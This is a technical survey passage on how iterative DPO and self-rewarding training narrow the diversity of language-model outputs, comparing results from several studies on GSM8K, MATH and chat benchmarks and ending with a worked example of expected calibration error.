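Maths problems with known answers allow a fairly direct test of whether iterative DPO behaves as its theory predicts. With a right-or-wrong reward, exact updates preserve the proportions among correct solutions and among wrong ones, so diversity within each group should stay level even as mistakes become rarer. Two research teams tracked diversity over successive rounds, and both saw it fall in both groups.

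### Three loops, four tasks

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu and colleagues) trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on four tasks: GSM8K, MATH (harder competition problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and MBPP (short Python exercises). The paper counts supervised fine-tuning on each dataset as round 1. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.75, and a checker sorted them into right and wrong.

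They then trained the model in one of three ways. Iterative fine-tuning uses only the correct answers, with the ordinary supervised loss. Iterative DPO uses pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, with β at 0.3. The third loop alternates between the two. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy on a single attempt, in the best round of each loop:

| Task | Round 1 | Iterative fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
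|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH | 11.6% or 13.9% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| MBPP | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Mistral's starting score on MATH differs between the preprint and the conference version. The lower score comes from a table in the preprint, and the higher one is calculated from the gains that Wu and colleagues report in the conference version. Iterative DPO therefore added 3.7 points if the lower score is correct, or 1.4 if the higher one is.

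Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Which loop worked best depended mostly on how often the round 1 model was right. If more than half of its samples were correct, iterative DPO or the alternating loop worked best, and otherwise iterative fine-tuning did. This rule fits 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, all except Mistral on MATH, where the alternating loop worked best although only 14% of the round 1 samples were correct.

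### Both groups of answers narrowed

Wu and colleagues measured the diversity of Mistral-7B's outputs in every round using distinct-n (averaged over sequences of one to five words), embedding diversity and, on GSM8K, distinct equations. All of these measures fell over the rounds, for both correct and wrong answers, under all three loops. The scores are plotted without printed values, so the size of the declines is less clear than their direction.

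The increase in the number of correct samples explains little of this. On GSM8K, 63% of the round 1 model's samples were correct, or about 31 of 50. If that share rose to 71%, in line with single-attempt accuracy, about 35 would be correct. In the earlier example of a problem with 20 equally likely solutions, this increase lowers distinct-n by only about 8%. It can't explain the drop in embedding diversity.

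The mix of problems also changes as a model improves, because a hard problem counts towards the average diversity of correct answers only once the model starts to solve it. Correct solutions to hard problems tend to be more varied, so this change should have raised the average. The fall in diversity therefore looks real, although sampling at 0.75 may exaggerate it. The fall also departs from the exact update.

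Iterative DPO kept slightly more embedding diversity than iterative fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct answers also narrowed outputs, even though it doesn't train against rejected answers, so the squeezing effect can't be the only cause of narrowing. DPO's advantage doesn't show that preference pairs protect diversity, because its smaller updates could explain the difference. For Mistral, each fine-tuning round made three passes over the data at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, while each DPO round made one pass at a tenth of that rate.

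Wu and colleagues repeated the alternating loop on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B, which is ten times larger, but they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. This model's solutions also became less varied, and its accuracy declined after the fourth round.

### More samples, less diversity

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) propose a way to preserve diversity. Their baseline, an ordinary iterative DPO loop, extends the evidence to six rounds. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GSM8K or MATH, then repeated DPO with β at 0.4 and the extra term for chosen solutions that Pang and colleagues used. In each round, the model wrote either 10 or 50 solutions per training question. They formed at most five pairs per question from these solutions and trained the model on all the pairs collected so far.

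Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 on MATH, usually peaking between rounds 4 and 6. Diversity declined throughout, and it declined more when the model wrote 50 solutions per question. The table shows the baseline in its best round:

| Dataset and samples per question | Accuracy | Distinct-n, correct | Distinct-n, wrong | Embedding diversity, correct | Embedding diversity, wrong |
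|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 10 | 70.4% | 0.345 | 0.454 | 0.111 | 0.168 |
| GSM8K, 50 | 71.8% | 0.309 | 0.380 | 0.106 | 0.168 |
| MATH, 10 | 17.6% | 0.647 | 0.557 | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| MATH, 50 | 18.6% | 0.612 | 0.540 | 0.228 | 0.283 |

Within each dataset, the two versions have nearly the same accuracy and so nearly the same number of correct solutions, which means set size hardly affects the comparison. However, the best round may differ between versions, and a difference as small as 0.111 against 0.106 could easily be noise. The differences in distinct-n on GSM8K and in both measures on MATH are more convincing.

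Writing more solutions per question made the narrowing worse, which is evidence against chance losses in small samples being the main cause. One likely reason is that the limit of five pairs per question applied however many solutions the model wrote, so the extra solutions added few correct ones to training. They did increase the number of questions that supplied any pairs. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting at least one wrong solution is 40% with 10 samples and 92% with 50. The model therefore trained more on easy questions, with rarer mistakes as the rejected answers. Both the larger number of updates and the squeezing effect could then reduce diversity. Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

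The accuracy figures also show how far real training is from the exact update. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.4, one exact round raises that to about 95%. On GSM8K's test problems, six real rounds raised average accuracy only from about 60% to just over 70%, yet the correct solutions became noticeably more alike, whereas the exact update would have preserved their variety.

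### Easy problems lost the most

Qin and colleagues also sorted problems into five levels of difficulty by the share of 50 sampled solutions that were correct. The easiest level covers problems with at least 80% correct, and the hardest covers those with less than 20%. Over the rounds, diversity among correct solutions fell by 43.8% on the easiest problems and 19.7% on the hardest. Among wrong solutions, it fell by 53.4% on the easiest and 25.0% on the hardest.

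Set size would have produced the reverse pattern for correct solutions. The easiest problems start with at least 40 correct solutions out of 50, so their sets can grow by at most a quarter, while a hard problem can go from 3 correct solutions to 9. If the percentages refer to distinct-n, which tends to fall as a set grows, the hardest problems should show the larger artificial drop. Set size shouldn't matter if they refer to embedding diversity.

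The 53.4% figure is less reliable because the easiest problems have at most ten wrong solutions, and training leaves even fewer. When a problem has only one wrong solution left, there is no pair to compare, so the average depends on whether that problem counts as zero or is left out.

Other comparisons fit the pattern for correct solutions. Qin and colleagues saw a smaller loss on MATH than on GSM8K. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, supervised fine-tuning of the Think model left 36% of the base model's embedding diversity on GSM8K but 54% on MATH geometry. They suggest that easier tasks tend to have one dominant strategy and training concentrates on it. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answers, so their explanation for the larger losses on easy problems may apply more generally than squeezing.

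### Other training stages can remove more

Both round-by-round studies begin their curves after supervised fine-tuning, which can itself remove much of a model's diversity. Averaged over 15 tasks, the Olmo 3 Think model lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in a single DPO stage. The Instruct model lost 38% and 23% in the corresponding stages.

The 38% loss reflects a partial recovery, because the Instruct model's supervised training started from the supervised version of the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to broader data. The Instruct data came from more sources than the Think model's data, which was about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Wu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues fine-tuned on the solutions supplied with GSM8K and MATH, so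 their models may have lost less diversity at this stage.

The effect of DPO also varied between tasks. The table follows the Instruct model's embedding diversity on two kinds of maths problem:

| After | GSM8K, all answers | GSM8K, correct only | MATH algebra, all answers | MATH algebra, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.146 | 0.119 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.110 |
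| DPO | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The same DPO training restored the diversity of correct GSM8K solutions to the base model's level but reduced the diversity of correct algebra solutions by almost 40%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a distribution that supervised fine-tuning has narrowed too far. That might explain the result on GSM8K, where fine-tuning had removed much of the variety, but it doesn't explain why DPO made the algebra solutions less diverse than the GSM8K ones.

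This was one stage of DPO on a broad mix of prompts, not repeated rounds on maths problems with a checker. It shows that a DPO update doesn't always reduce diversity, but not whether an increase would last over several rounds.

Story writing lost diversity mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct model's embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.28 at that stage, then to 0.23 after DPO and 0.20 after reinforcement learning. The Think model's diversity had already fallen to 0.24 after supervised fine-tuning, close to its final 0.20. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the Instruct model's diversity from 0.41 to 0.14, and DPO lowered it to 0.10. These figures also come from single stages, so they don't measure how losses on writing or chat would add up over rounds.

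### Re-ranking or lost ability

A loss of diversity would matter most if a model could no longer solve problems that it used to solve. Wu and colleagues instead tested whether the later models had gained any new ability. They collected the test problems that a later model got right on its single most likely answer and the round 1 model got wrong, then gave the round 1 model up to 64 attempts at each. As the number of attempts grew, it solved nearly all of these problems at least once.

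They conclude that training mostly improved the choice among answers that the model could already produce. In one example, the model must work out how many grams of chips a person with 200 calories left can eat from a 300-gram bag containing 1,250 calories. In rounds 1 and 2, the most likely answer was 1,050 grams, which is three and a half bags. Samples from those rounds ranged from 40 to 1,200 grams, and some gave the right answer, 48. In a later round, 48 became the most likely answer.

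The strength of this evidence depends on the task. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one, whereas blind guessing would rarely work on GSM8K. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and a model that solves it 1% of the time has a 47% chance. Near-perfect scores therefore mean that the round 1 model could already solve most of the "newly solved" problems at least a few per cent of the time. Some successes may still have come from faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right number.

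DPO's theory predicts exactly this re-ranking, so the accuracy gains are consistent with the claimed target, but the narrowing among correct answers is not.

Wu and colleagues' test can't detect problems that the model has stopped solving, which requires measuring pass@k for the later models. In Qin and colleagues' baseline, pass@50 was stable over the rounds, at about 97.5% on GSM8K and around 60% on MATH in the best round. Qin and colleagues also interpret the results as re-ranking.

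On GSM8K this result was almost guaranteed. Only about 33 of the 1,319 test problems remained unsolved after 50 attempts, and pass@50 doesn't change when the model goes from solving a problem in ten ways to solving it in one. MATH leaves more room for change, but gains on some problems could still offset losses on others and keep the average stable. For example, if one problem's success rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would fall from 92% to 22%.

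In one of the DPO stages that Karouzos and colleagues measured, the Instruct model's pass@16 on MATH geometry fell from 61.0% to 54.9%, and its embedding diversity fell from 0.179 to 0.096. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@16 to 63.3%, but diversity barely recovered, reaching 0.101. Accuracy on a single attempt also fell and then rose, from 26.5% to 23.0% and then 42.6%. The temporary drop in pass@16 therefore looks more like a general decline in skill at geometry than a result of less varied answers.

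Losing diversity may do more harm to majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common final answer is used. With 16 votes on GSM8K, the base model's accuracy rose by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. But Karouzos and colleagues also compared two models with about 49% accuracy on MATH algebra, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and a model that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The second model had twice the diversity among correct solutions and gained 15 points from voting, while the first gained 7.

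Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of correct solutions. But voting counts only final answers, so the number of routes to the right one makes no difference. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common and the wrong answers are scattered. The narrowing among wrong solutions is therefore more worrying for voting, because a wrong answer shared by many solutions can get more votes than the right one.

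### From GSM8K to MATH algebra

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of problem makes a model worse at others. They trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on MATH's algebra problems. Accuracy over all five difficulty levels fell as iterative fine-tuning and the alternating loop went on, but improved noticeably under iterative DPO.

They also calculated the gap between the easiest and hardest levels as a share of accuracy on the easiest:

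$$\text{group disparity}=\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1}-\text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}.$$

This gap widened under all three loops. Wu and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO improved performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, and suggest that the loss of diversity may be the cause.

The gap between easy and hard problems can widen even when the model improves on both. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 10% to 11% on level 5, the disparity would rise from 0.75 to 0.78. Only a drop in level 5 accuracy would show that the model had become worse at hard problems.

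The connection with diversity is also weak. Iterative fine-tuning and iterative DPO narrowed the model's solutions by broadly similar amounts but had opposite overall effects on algebra. Llama-2-70B's solutions also narrowed during the alternating loop, but it became somewhat better at MATH, whereas the loop had made the 7-billion-parameter model worse. Diversity may still matter for transfer, but something else must have a large influence in these experiments.

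### Variety among acceptable answers

Much of the lost diversity arguably had no value. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety is useful only among answers good enough to use, since random text is extremely varied but worthless. They therefore measure "effective semantic diversity", which counts differences in meaning only among answers that meet a quality standard.

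One study tested Llama models before and after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. Each programming task describes the inputs and lets the model decide what to compute from them. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input, and two valid programs count as having the same meaning if they return the same outputs. Another language model rates the stories for quality and similarity.

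In both settings, preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. On the programming tasks, their valid programs varied less than the other models' did, but they wrote so many more valid programs that the total variety was greater.

The measure may inflate this result. For programs, Shypula and colleagues average over pairs and count a pair as different if only one of the programs is valid. A model that writes the same valid program half the time and broken code the rest of the time would score about 0.5, even though only one of its programs is usable. A model that rarely writes valid code could therefore raise its score by repeating one valid program more often. Their formula for stories doesn't have this problem, because a pair gets credit only in proportion to the quality of both answers.

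The basic argument doesn't depend on that formula. In the earlier example with 20 equally likely correct solutions, 50 samples from a model that is right 20% of the time contain about 8 different correct solutions. If training raises accuracy to 80% but eliminates half of the solutions, 50 samples contain almost all of the remaining 10. The samples therefore include more distinct correct solutions than before, even though the model can now produce only half as many.

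How far this applies to iterative DPO depends on how much accuracy can still rise. If only correct solutions count, the story formula reduces to the square of accuracy times the embedding diversity among correct solutions. These estimates assume that Qin and colleagues' percentages refer to embedding diversity. On the easiest problems, accuracy can rise from 80% to 100% at most, which would multiply effective diversity by 1.56. With the 43.8% loss of embedding diversity included, effective diversity would still fall by at least 12%. On a hard problem where accuracy rises from 10% to 15%, effective diversity would increase by about 80%, despite the 19.7% loss of embedding diversity.

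## Rounds in which the model grades its own answers

In self-rewarding training, the model grades its own answers, so each update also changes the grader, unlike a maths checker, which gives the same solution the same verdict in every round. Output diversity could fall faster if the model's grades increasingly favour its own habits, or more slowly if it starts giving different answers similar grades.

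Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B. A fixed helper model wrote each new request after reading eight examples, and a filter removed requests whose wording was too close to others. Of the four answers to each request, the one with the highest average grade became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The DPO loss uses only the order of the two grades, so a pair graded 4.3 and 3.0 counts no more than one graded 4.3 and 4.0. The first self-graded round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

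Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model to help decide whether to stop each round early. They saved the model they were training every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare each save's answers with those from the previous one.

### Higher win rates and longer answers

The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column gives the share of answer pairs that the model's own grades put in the same order as human rankings.

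| Model | Win rate | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ (supervised) | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| M₂ | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M₃ | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The paper doesn't give a unit for length, but AlpacaEval normally counts characters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings, so length may explain part of the rise in win rate. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. The later models had a growing advantage over a supervised baseline, but length could have influenced these judgments too.

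They report no measure of diversity, and the growth in answer length would make one hard to interpret. In English text, the number of different words grows very roughly with the square root of the length. If M₁ and M₃ had the same habits of word choice, the 2.3-fold increase in length would therefore lower distinct-1 (different words divided by total words) by about 35%. Entropy per answer instead rises with length, so M₃ could have half the entropy per token of M₁ and still have 17% more per answer.

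Cutting all answers to the same length would help with distinct-n, but the metric would then cover only the openings of M₃'s answers, which may be more formulaic than the rest. Variation in length is also a form of diversity, and neither distinct-n nor embedding diversity is designed to detect its loss, as when a model that used to give both short and long answers to a question now gives only long ones.

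### A grader that changes with the answers

With exact updates and a moving reference, the grades add up over rounds. If $r_t$ is the grade that the model gives in round $t$, then

$$p_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_0(x,y)+r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_{T-1}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a model answers half the time with a bulleted list and half the time in paragraphs, and the two are equally good. At first it grades lists 0.1 points higher, and β is 0.1. If this bias stays constant, lists make up 95% of answers after three rounds. If training on lists doubles the bias each round, to 0.2 and then 0.4, lists make up 99.9%. If the grades converge instead and the bias halves each round, lists make up only 85%.

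A model's outputs can become less diverse even without a bias in the grading. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that expected entropy falls when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples with the same reward for all of them, even if that reward is −1. This resembles the random drift caused by small samples. Self-grading would add to this effect if the model consistently scored some kinds of answers higher than others.

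Yuan and colleagues' results give little sign that the model's grading moved away from human judgment, since its agreement with human rankings rose in both rounds. But the gain was only about three points, and chance could account for much of it if the 541 test examples are individual answers. At an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, the test would then have only about 190 prompts. The test also uses answers written by people, so it can't show whether the model had come to overrate answers in its own style.

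When Yuan and colleagues left out the seed examples of grading, the model's scores typically converged to 4 out of 5, and it didn't always follow the scoring format. Because equal scores produce no preference pair, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. Even the human-ranked seed data had so many scores of 4 that they discarded some before training.

### Chosen and rejected answers grow alike

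No published study appears to track entropy, distinct-n or embedding diversity over the rounds of a self-rewarding run, so the evidence for narrowing is indirect. The closest to a direct measure comes from *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four self-graded rounds on Llama-3.1-8B and compared the chosen and rejected answers in each.

The cosine similarity between the two answers rose rapidly. Over the same rounds, the difference between the scores they received from a fixed outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute both changes to a loss of diversity in the model's answers.

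The similarity result supports this more strongly than the scores do. The chosen and rejected answers respond to the same prompt, so one minus their similarity measures the embedding diversity of the pair. However, this covers only the highest- and lowest-graded answers, and the vectors come from a language model's last layer. If that was the model being trained, the encoder also changed between rounds, which could explain some of the rise in similarity.

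The shrinking score difference has several possible explanations. The model's own grades determine which answers form the pair, and GPT-4o-mini then scores them. If both sets of grades are roughly normally distributed, the expected difference is

$$\text{expected difference}=k\,\rho\,s,$$

where $k$ depends on the number of answers per prompt, $\rho$ is the correlation between the two graders, and $s$ is the spread of GPT-4o-mini's scores among answers to the same prompt. A ninefold drop could mean that the spread fell to a ninth, or that the spread and the correlation each fell to a third. The spread could also fall without any narrowing, because answers that are all excellent get similar scores on a five-point scale even if they have little else in common.

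Similar pairs also affect training. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin inside the logistic function. If two 100-token answers start with the same 90 tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel and only the last ten affect the update. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the length of the last bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations. They conclude that the gradient vanishes and training collapses as the representations converge.

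Their benchmark results are less dramatic:

| Round | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Arena-Hard score | AlpacaEval answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 | 1,324 |
| 0 | 10.99% | 13.29% | 6.7 | 1,567 |
| 1 | 15.71% | 17.00% | 7.7 | 1,789 |
| 2 | 17.08% | 17.54% | 9.4 | 1,865 |
| 3 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 | 1,882 |

The win rate was still rising in the last round, even after correcting for length. Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, dropped slightly at the end, but well within the margin of error. A weaker gradient also doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally smaller steps, because Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Noise may be the more immediate problem, because DPO trains on each pair as a definite preference even when the two answers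 are about equally good and the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

If the training signal does fade as answers grow more alike, the loss of diversity slows over time. A model that always gave the same answer would produce no preference pairs to train on, so it would stop changing, whether or not the answer was good. Wang, Wang and colleagues took many of the rejected answers from the initial model, which kept the difference in scores between chosen and rejected answers from shrinking as much.

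They also trained a SPIN model for comparison. Over four rounds, its average answer length on AlpacaEval went from 1,712 to 1,150, then 1,705, then 1,404. Answer length rose and fell in the same rounds for a variant that used the lowest-graded of several generated answers as the rejected one. Exact SPIN updates produce this kind of alternation when β is below 1, but these results are only a hint of overshooting, because there were only four rounds and each used different prompts and dataset answers. They do show that answers don't necessarily keep getting longer under repeated preference training.

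### Rankings that change between rounds

A preference can build up over rounds only if the grader keeps it from one round to the next. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having successive models rank the same five answers to each prompt. The Llama-2 and Llama-3 models it used, with about 7 billion parameters, graded poorly when given a rubric, so the reward was the increase in an answer's log probability since the start, $\log p_t(y\mid x)-\log p_0(y\mid x)$.

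They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. For ordinary self-rewarding training on Llama-3, τ was −0.22 between M₁ and M₂ and −0.08 between M₂ and M₃, so the models disagreed on 61% of pairs in the first comparison and 54% in the second. The two models picked the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, while random rankings would do so for 5%.

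Exact updates would have given a τ of 1, because with this reward they multiply every difference in $\log(p_t/p_0)$ by the same positive number, which keeps the order the same and makes the differences larger. The measured values and their standard deviation across prompts, about 0.4, are close to what random rankings would give. These small models therefore did not show the self-reinforcing preference that the formula predicts.

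Inconsistent grades can still concentrate probability, but more slowly than consistent ones. If an answer's grades are independent across rounds and have the same spread each time, the spread of their sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After four rounds, it is twice the spread of a single round, compared with four times if each answer gets the same grade every round. When the grades are independent, chance largely determines which answers become more probable.

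Llama-3's average accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks barely changed, from 80.2% after supervised training to 81.0% and then 80.7%. Llama-2's fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then 40.1%, more than one might expect from noise alone. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced the self-grades with an outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' own training labels, Llama-2 reached 59.4%, so self-grading was a large part of the problem.

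*CREAM* also includes a proof that a two-step version of this training converges. The model alternates between labeling the pairs and training on the labels. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss can't go below zero, so it must converge. The proof treats the generated answers as fixed, whereas real rounds draw new ones. Even if the proof allowed for new answers, one could infer little about the model's output distribution from the loss converging, because a model can bring the loss on its own labels close to zero by becoming extremely confident in them, whether or not they are right.

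### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why self-rewarding training improves models instead of making them degenerate. In their analysis the reward is simply the log probability that the current model gives an answer, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log p_t(y\mid x)$. There is no rubric and no written judgement. With the latest model as the reference, DPO's formula then gives

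$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

The equation here follows the usual convention for β, as does the paper's loss function, although one of the paper's other formulas inverts β. The update has the same effect on the probabilities of whole answers as lowering the temperature. At β = 1, it squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer A 60% of the time and the right answer B 40% of the time. With β at 1, the rounds go as follows:

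| Round | A (wrong) | B (right) | Condition number | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.1, a single round would take A to 98.9%.

The condition number is the quantity at the centre of Fu and colleagues' theory. If $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely answer to a prompt, it is

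$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

A model that always gives the same answer to each prompt has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible value, and a model with 20 equally likely answers has a condition number of 20. The number can be much higher for long answers. If the most likely answer is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the condition number is about 38,000. Fu and colleagues call a model with a high condition number "ill-conditioned" because it lacks confidence in its outputs. But the condition number also measures variety, so lowering it narrows the distribution.

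Their contraction result bounds the condition number after $T$ rounds:

$$\kappa_T\;\le\;U+q^{T}(\kappa_0-U),\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples per round, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run, including the initial one, gives to its most likely answer on any prompt. Since $q$ is below 1, the influence of the starting value $\kappa_0$ shrinks by a constant factor each round, and the bound approaches $U$. This fixed point is a number that limits how spread out the model's answers can be, but it doesn't determine their distribution. For example, a model that always answers A has the same condition number as one that always answers B.

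The main theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

$$\frac{a+b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}},\qquad a=c^{-1/2},\qquad b_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,q^{(T-1)/2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between a favourite answer and the runner-up. The theorem thus promises that with enough data, the model will put nearly all its probability on one answer for most prompts. No human preference, correct answer or other outside standard appears in it. Fu and colleagues themselves write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. They describe a second stage of efficient statistical learning, but the quantity that improves there is still the model's confidence in its own favourite.

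Under these definitions, the theorem guarantees internal consistency, which a more concentrated model satisfies better. In the example, the model meets the criterion for δ = 0.1 from round 3 on, even though it almost always gives the wrong answer. A model that kept 20 equally good answers in equal proportions would not meet it. The theorem predicts narrowing, so a finding that self-rewarding models had narrowed would not contradict it.

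Its evidence for repeated rounds is also weaker than it looks. Because $c$ is the lowest confidence anywhere in the run, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and $b_T$ can't exceed $a$. More rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half. The formula for the number of rounds needed to overcome a poor start contains $\log(c\kappa_0)$, which is zero or negative under the same definitions. Real models might still improve much faster than the bound does.

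For long answers, the bound may be too loose to use. In the 100-token example, $c$ is 1 in 38,000. With δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, each round would need about 15 million examples before the bound dropped below 100%, even without the omitted factors.

The theorem doesn't cover Yuan and colleagues' loop, where a rubric can score a rare answer above a common one, or the reward in *CREAM*, which subtracts the initial model's log probability. Fu and colleagues say their decaying term fits the large early gains and later plateau in earlier experiments, including Yuan and colleagues'. But the AlpacaEval win rate in Yuan and colleagues' experiment rose by 5.4 points in the first self-graded round and 5.1 in the second, so it had hardly begun to level off.

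### When the model also writes the prompts

If a model writes its own prompts, training can narrow the range of tasks as well as the range of answers. A test of answer diversity on a fixed set of prompts could miss the narrowing of tasks. Yuan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having the fixed helper write the prompts. In a side test, they had M₁, M₂ and M₃ write prompts from 30 sets of examples and judged by hand that all three could produce new ones every time. The test did not measure how varied each model's prompts would be over thousands of requests.

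*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at prompt variety over five rounds of R-Zero, a different kind of self-play. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another, the Solver, answers them. R-Zero trains both by reinforcement learning, using GRPO instead of DPO. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's most common answer accounts for half of its attempts, a sign that the question is suitably difficult. The Challenger is also penalised for questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch.

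The penalty decreased over the rounds, but the questions may not have become more varied, because questions, like solutions, can differ in wording and still use the same method. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits there are among 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 legs, and another how many cars there are among 35 cars and motorbikes with 94 wheels. They share few words, but the same two equations solve both.

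To compare skills, Li and colleagues had a code-writing model turn each question into a short program for solving it, with names such as "rabbits" replaced by variables. They then compared embeddings of the programs. By this measure, questions became more alike both within a round and across rounds. They also had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it labeled as repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

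That share should rise somewhat over the rounds, because later questions have a larger pool of earlier ones to match. But pool size alone doesn't explain the rise under R-Zero. The pool also grew under Li and colleagues' own method, which penalizes similarity to questions from earlier rounds, yet the share fell from 59% to 53%.

With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, R-Zero's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to a peak of 49.1 in round 3, then lost nearly all of that gain, falling to 42.9 by round 5. The larger Qwen3-8B declined less, from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1. These figures come from reinforcement learning, so scores under self-rewarding DPO with self-written prompts might decline at a different rate or not at all.

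Repetitive questions may not be the only reason for the decline. R-Zero has no answer key, so the Solver trains towards its own most common answer, and a mistake that is common enough becomes the training target. Repetition does seem to contribute, though. Li and colleagues' method also relied on majority answers, yet it improved through round 5, and its score dropped from 52.6 to 49.6 when they removed the part that uses earlier questions.

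## Confidence and calibration over rounds

A model trained to match its own most common answer, as the Solver in R-Zero is, will usually give that answer more often, whether or not the answer is right. People often treat agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is reliable, so this loss of diversity can make a model look more certain than its accuracy justifies.

### Expected calibration error

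A model's confidence is well calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. (Entropy calibration is a different property, which compares a model's entropy with its log loss.) Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

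Researchers commonly use ten bins, but three are enough for an example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.125. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

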